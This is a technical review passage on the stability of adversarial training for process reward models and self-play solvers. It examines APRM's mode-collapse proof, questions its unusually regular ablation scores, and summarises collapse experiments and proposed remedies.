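The theorem's conclusion would hold in a zero-sum game, where the players' effects on each other cancel out, or if the penalties were large enough compared with the rewards. APRM is a general-sum game, and its training settings give the penalty and the bonus a weight of only 0.01 each, so the theorem doesn't establish that the training is stable. This isn't evidence that the training is unstable, since the injector and the critic still have mostly opposed interests.

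### The proof against mode collapse

Juneja and colleagues also offer a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. If the injector's starting policy gives an output $a$ the probability $\pi_0(a)$, and that output has an expected reward of $V(a)$, the best policy under the penalty is

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{V(a)/\tau}.$$

The exponential is always positive, so every output that was possible at the start remains possible. The paper concludes from this that the injector can't collapse to a small set of outputs.

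But a possible output can still be very rare. Suppose two planted errors are equally likely at the start, and the critic always misses one and always catches the other, so their rewards differ by 1. With $\tau=0.1$, the best policy plants the missed error $e^{10}$ times as often as the other, or about 22,000 times. At the value of 0.01 that Juneja and colleagues list for training, a reward gap of only 0.1 gives the same ratio, as when the critic misses one error in 30% of cases and the other in 20%. The entropy bonus reduces the ratio for this gap to $e^5$, or about 150, when both coefficients are 0.01. A developer who looked at a few hundred of the injector's outputs would still see almost nothing but the preferred error.

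The guarantee also adds little, because a language model already gives every possible text a probability above zero, with or without a penalty. A model that writes the same sentence 9,999 times out of 10,000 still satisfies the theorem, so finding out whether an injector has collapsed requires measurement.

### How much the stabilisers helped APRM

To test two of the stabilising terms, Juneja and colleagues removed them and used the resulting critics to guide GPT-OSS-20B. The last two rows of the table come from their main comparison, which used the same solver.

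| Critic or method | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| Without optimistic updates | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Without either | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
| ReST-MCTS | 91.0 | 68.3 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| Tree of thoughts | 87.6 | 67.6 | 85.6 | 80.7 |

Removing the entropy bonus lowered APRM's overall score by 4.3 points, removing optimistic updates lowered it by 6.0, and removing both lowered it by 6.8. Independent effects would add up to 10.3 points, so the two effects appear to overlap considerably. Without optimistic updates, APRM scored lower than ReST-MCTS on all three benchmarks. Without both stabilisers, it also scored lower than tree of thoughts, which uses no trained critic. If these results are right, adversarial training was worthwhile only with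 the stabilisers.

However, the scores are strangely regular. On each benchmark, the score is 95% of the full method's without the entropy bonus, 93% without optimistic updates, and 92% without either. All twelve scores, including the overall ones, fit this pattern to within about a tenth of a point. Separate training runs shouldn't lose the same proportion on three different benchmarks, especially when chance alone can move a score on 250 problems by about two points. Similarly, in the SciBench results with Gemma-3-12B, APRM's scores are 3% to 4% higher than those of ReST-MCTS in all ten subjects. The paper doesn't comment on either pattern. The ablation may show which way each change moves the scores, but an independent run is needed to confirm the sizes of the losses.

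### Runs that collapsed in 2026

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, made training collapse on purpose to find out what causes it. They used a game without planted errors, in which a 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and then predicted their output. They varied a *gate* and the solver's reward. The gate, which corresponds to the validity check in this report, admitted a program to the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The reward depended either on the true output or on how many of the solver's sixteen answers agreed.

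The researchers repeated the experiment with a small artificial language in which every program returns a single whole number, so no output could be ambiguous. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training. Where it shows a range, the two runs differ in how the researchers rewarded the problem-writer.

| Training | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 53% |
| Gate, reward for the true output | 71% | 61% |
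| Gate, reward for agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| No gate, reward for the true output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| No gate, reward for agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the gate, the model learned in every run, even when the solver never received the true output. Without it, the model lost nearly all of its original skill in every Python run. The solver that was rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. The solver that was rewarded for the true output failed because the problem-writer produced programs whose output varied from run to run (Python can print a set of items in any order, for example), so the reward stopped depending on the quality of the answer.

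Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is enough without the gate holds only where outputs can be ambiguous. In the artificial language, solvers trained without the gate and rewarded for the true output didn't improve, but they stayed near their starting accuracy. The gate alone kept training stable with both rewards, so the experiments don't support the stronger claim in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) that collapse is the default when either the gate or the reward fails.

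The clearest warning sign was the gap between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right. Without the gate, this gap reached almost 100 points within about 200 steps. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the rejected programs, the gap rose from 16 to 44 points, while accuracy on new problems of the same kind barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% let through, but only 0.4% with 40%. An average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value at 40%, so a broad benchmark can miss a collapse on the task in training.

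When Pu and colleagues trained with the strict gate for 150 steps and then let 5% of the rejected programs through, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that kept the strict gate. They take this as evidence that loosening the gate doesn't help even after training has settled. But letting the same 5% through from the beginning did almost no harm, and it is unclear why starting later would do more. The runs may vary a lot, in which case the exact thresholds are uncertain.

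The strict gate had a limit too, because late in training it admitted fewer than 1% of the problem-writer's outputs to the training data. Learning was fast for about the first 160 steps, slowed while the solver practised on stored problems, and stopped when it had exhausted them. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems instead of loosening the gate.

These are games between a problem-writer and a solver, so the numbers don't transfer directly to an injector and a critic. The closest equivalent would be an error-planting game that labelled steps using the critic's own majority vote, but none of the main systems does this.

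*DARC* (2026) examines another source of instability, the use of a moving target. In its simplified model, a question of difficulty $\tau$ (here a difficulty, not a penalty weight) meets a solver of ability $\phi$, and the solver succeeds with probability

$$v=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\phi-\tau)}}.$$

The question-writer earns $-\left|v-\tfrac12\right|$, so its best question always has $\tau=\phi$, a target that moves as the solver improves. The reward's slope is about ¼ just below the target and about −¼ just above it, so the gradient doesn't shrink as the question-writer gets close. With a step size of 0.4, each update changes $\tau$ by about 0.1, so questions that are 0.04 too easy are followed by ones that are 0.06 too hard, then 0.04 too easy again. Choosing questions from a range of difficulties would reduce this oscillation somewhat. *DARC* recommends decoupling the training of the two models,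 which gives up some adaptation for stability.

### Remedies and their evidence

In *fictitious play*, an old idea from game theory, each player responds to the mixture of all its opponent's past strategies instead of only the latest one. In the cycling example, the injector's share of slips swings between about 36% and 69% during the first circuit but averages 50.1%. A critic trained equally on all the injectors from that circuit would have almost no reason to favour either type of error.

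APRM, SPC and the prover–verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues all keep training their critics on errors from earlier injectors. Storing these errors takes very little space, but training on them uses time that the critic could spend on its current weaknesses. The ablation of Juneja and colleagues leaves the old errors in place throughout, so it can't measure how much they contribute.

**Opponents of similar strength.** SPC's critic improved in its second round when Chen and colleagues paired the stronger injector with an older critic, and got worse when they paired the two newest players. Part of the benefit may come from a balanced game producing more useful examples. SPC's critic writes four critiques of each planted error, and errors that get both right and wrong critiques are the most useful. At the unbalanced game's 13.2% win rate, at most 43% of errors would be expected to get such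 a mixture, compared with 78% at a 32.5% win rate. For a critic that misses 2% of errors, the figure is below 8%, so a critic needs more planted errors for the same amount of practice as it improves.

**Several players on each side.** *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes methods in which separate groups of models develop together and evaluate each other, so that no model's training depends only on its own judgment. The teams of four in Pahwa and colleagues' security game serve a similar purpose. Larger groups need more computation, and a group can still collapse if all its members learn the same trick.

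**Rewards for variety.** An injector that earns its reward from one kind of error has no incentive to find others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a security setting by giving a simulated attacker more reward for successes that its earlier successes don't already explain. In *CompassPlay*, a novelty term nearly eliminated the copying of reference problems. But varied errors aren't necessarily realistic, and an edit that no programmer would make can earn a high novelty score.

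A GAN learns to imitate real examples, so realism is part of its goal. An injector that only has to defeat a critic or challenge a fixer has no such goal, and Anchored Self-Play partly restores it by using reference bugs and rewarding similarity to them. To test whether these bugs help without self-play, Choi and colleagues trained a fixer directly on the correct solutions to bugs from the same four sources. Its fix rate fell from 58.3% to 46.5% on human bugs and from 30.8% to 18.1% on human-edited bugs, though it rose slightly on the two models' errors. Realistic bugs were therefore not enough, and the way the fixer learned from them also mattered.

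Choi and colleagues also trained and tested on separate parts of a second dataset, DebugBench, where Anchored Self-Play repaired 66.3% of the bugs, compared with 58.7% for ordinary self-play. They then grouped BugSourceBench tasks by how closely the injector's bugs resembled the reference bugs. Anchored Self-Play did better within every group, so more realistic bugs can't fully explain its lead.
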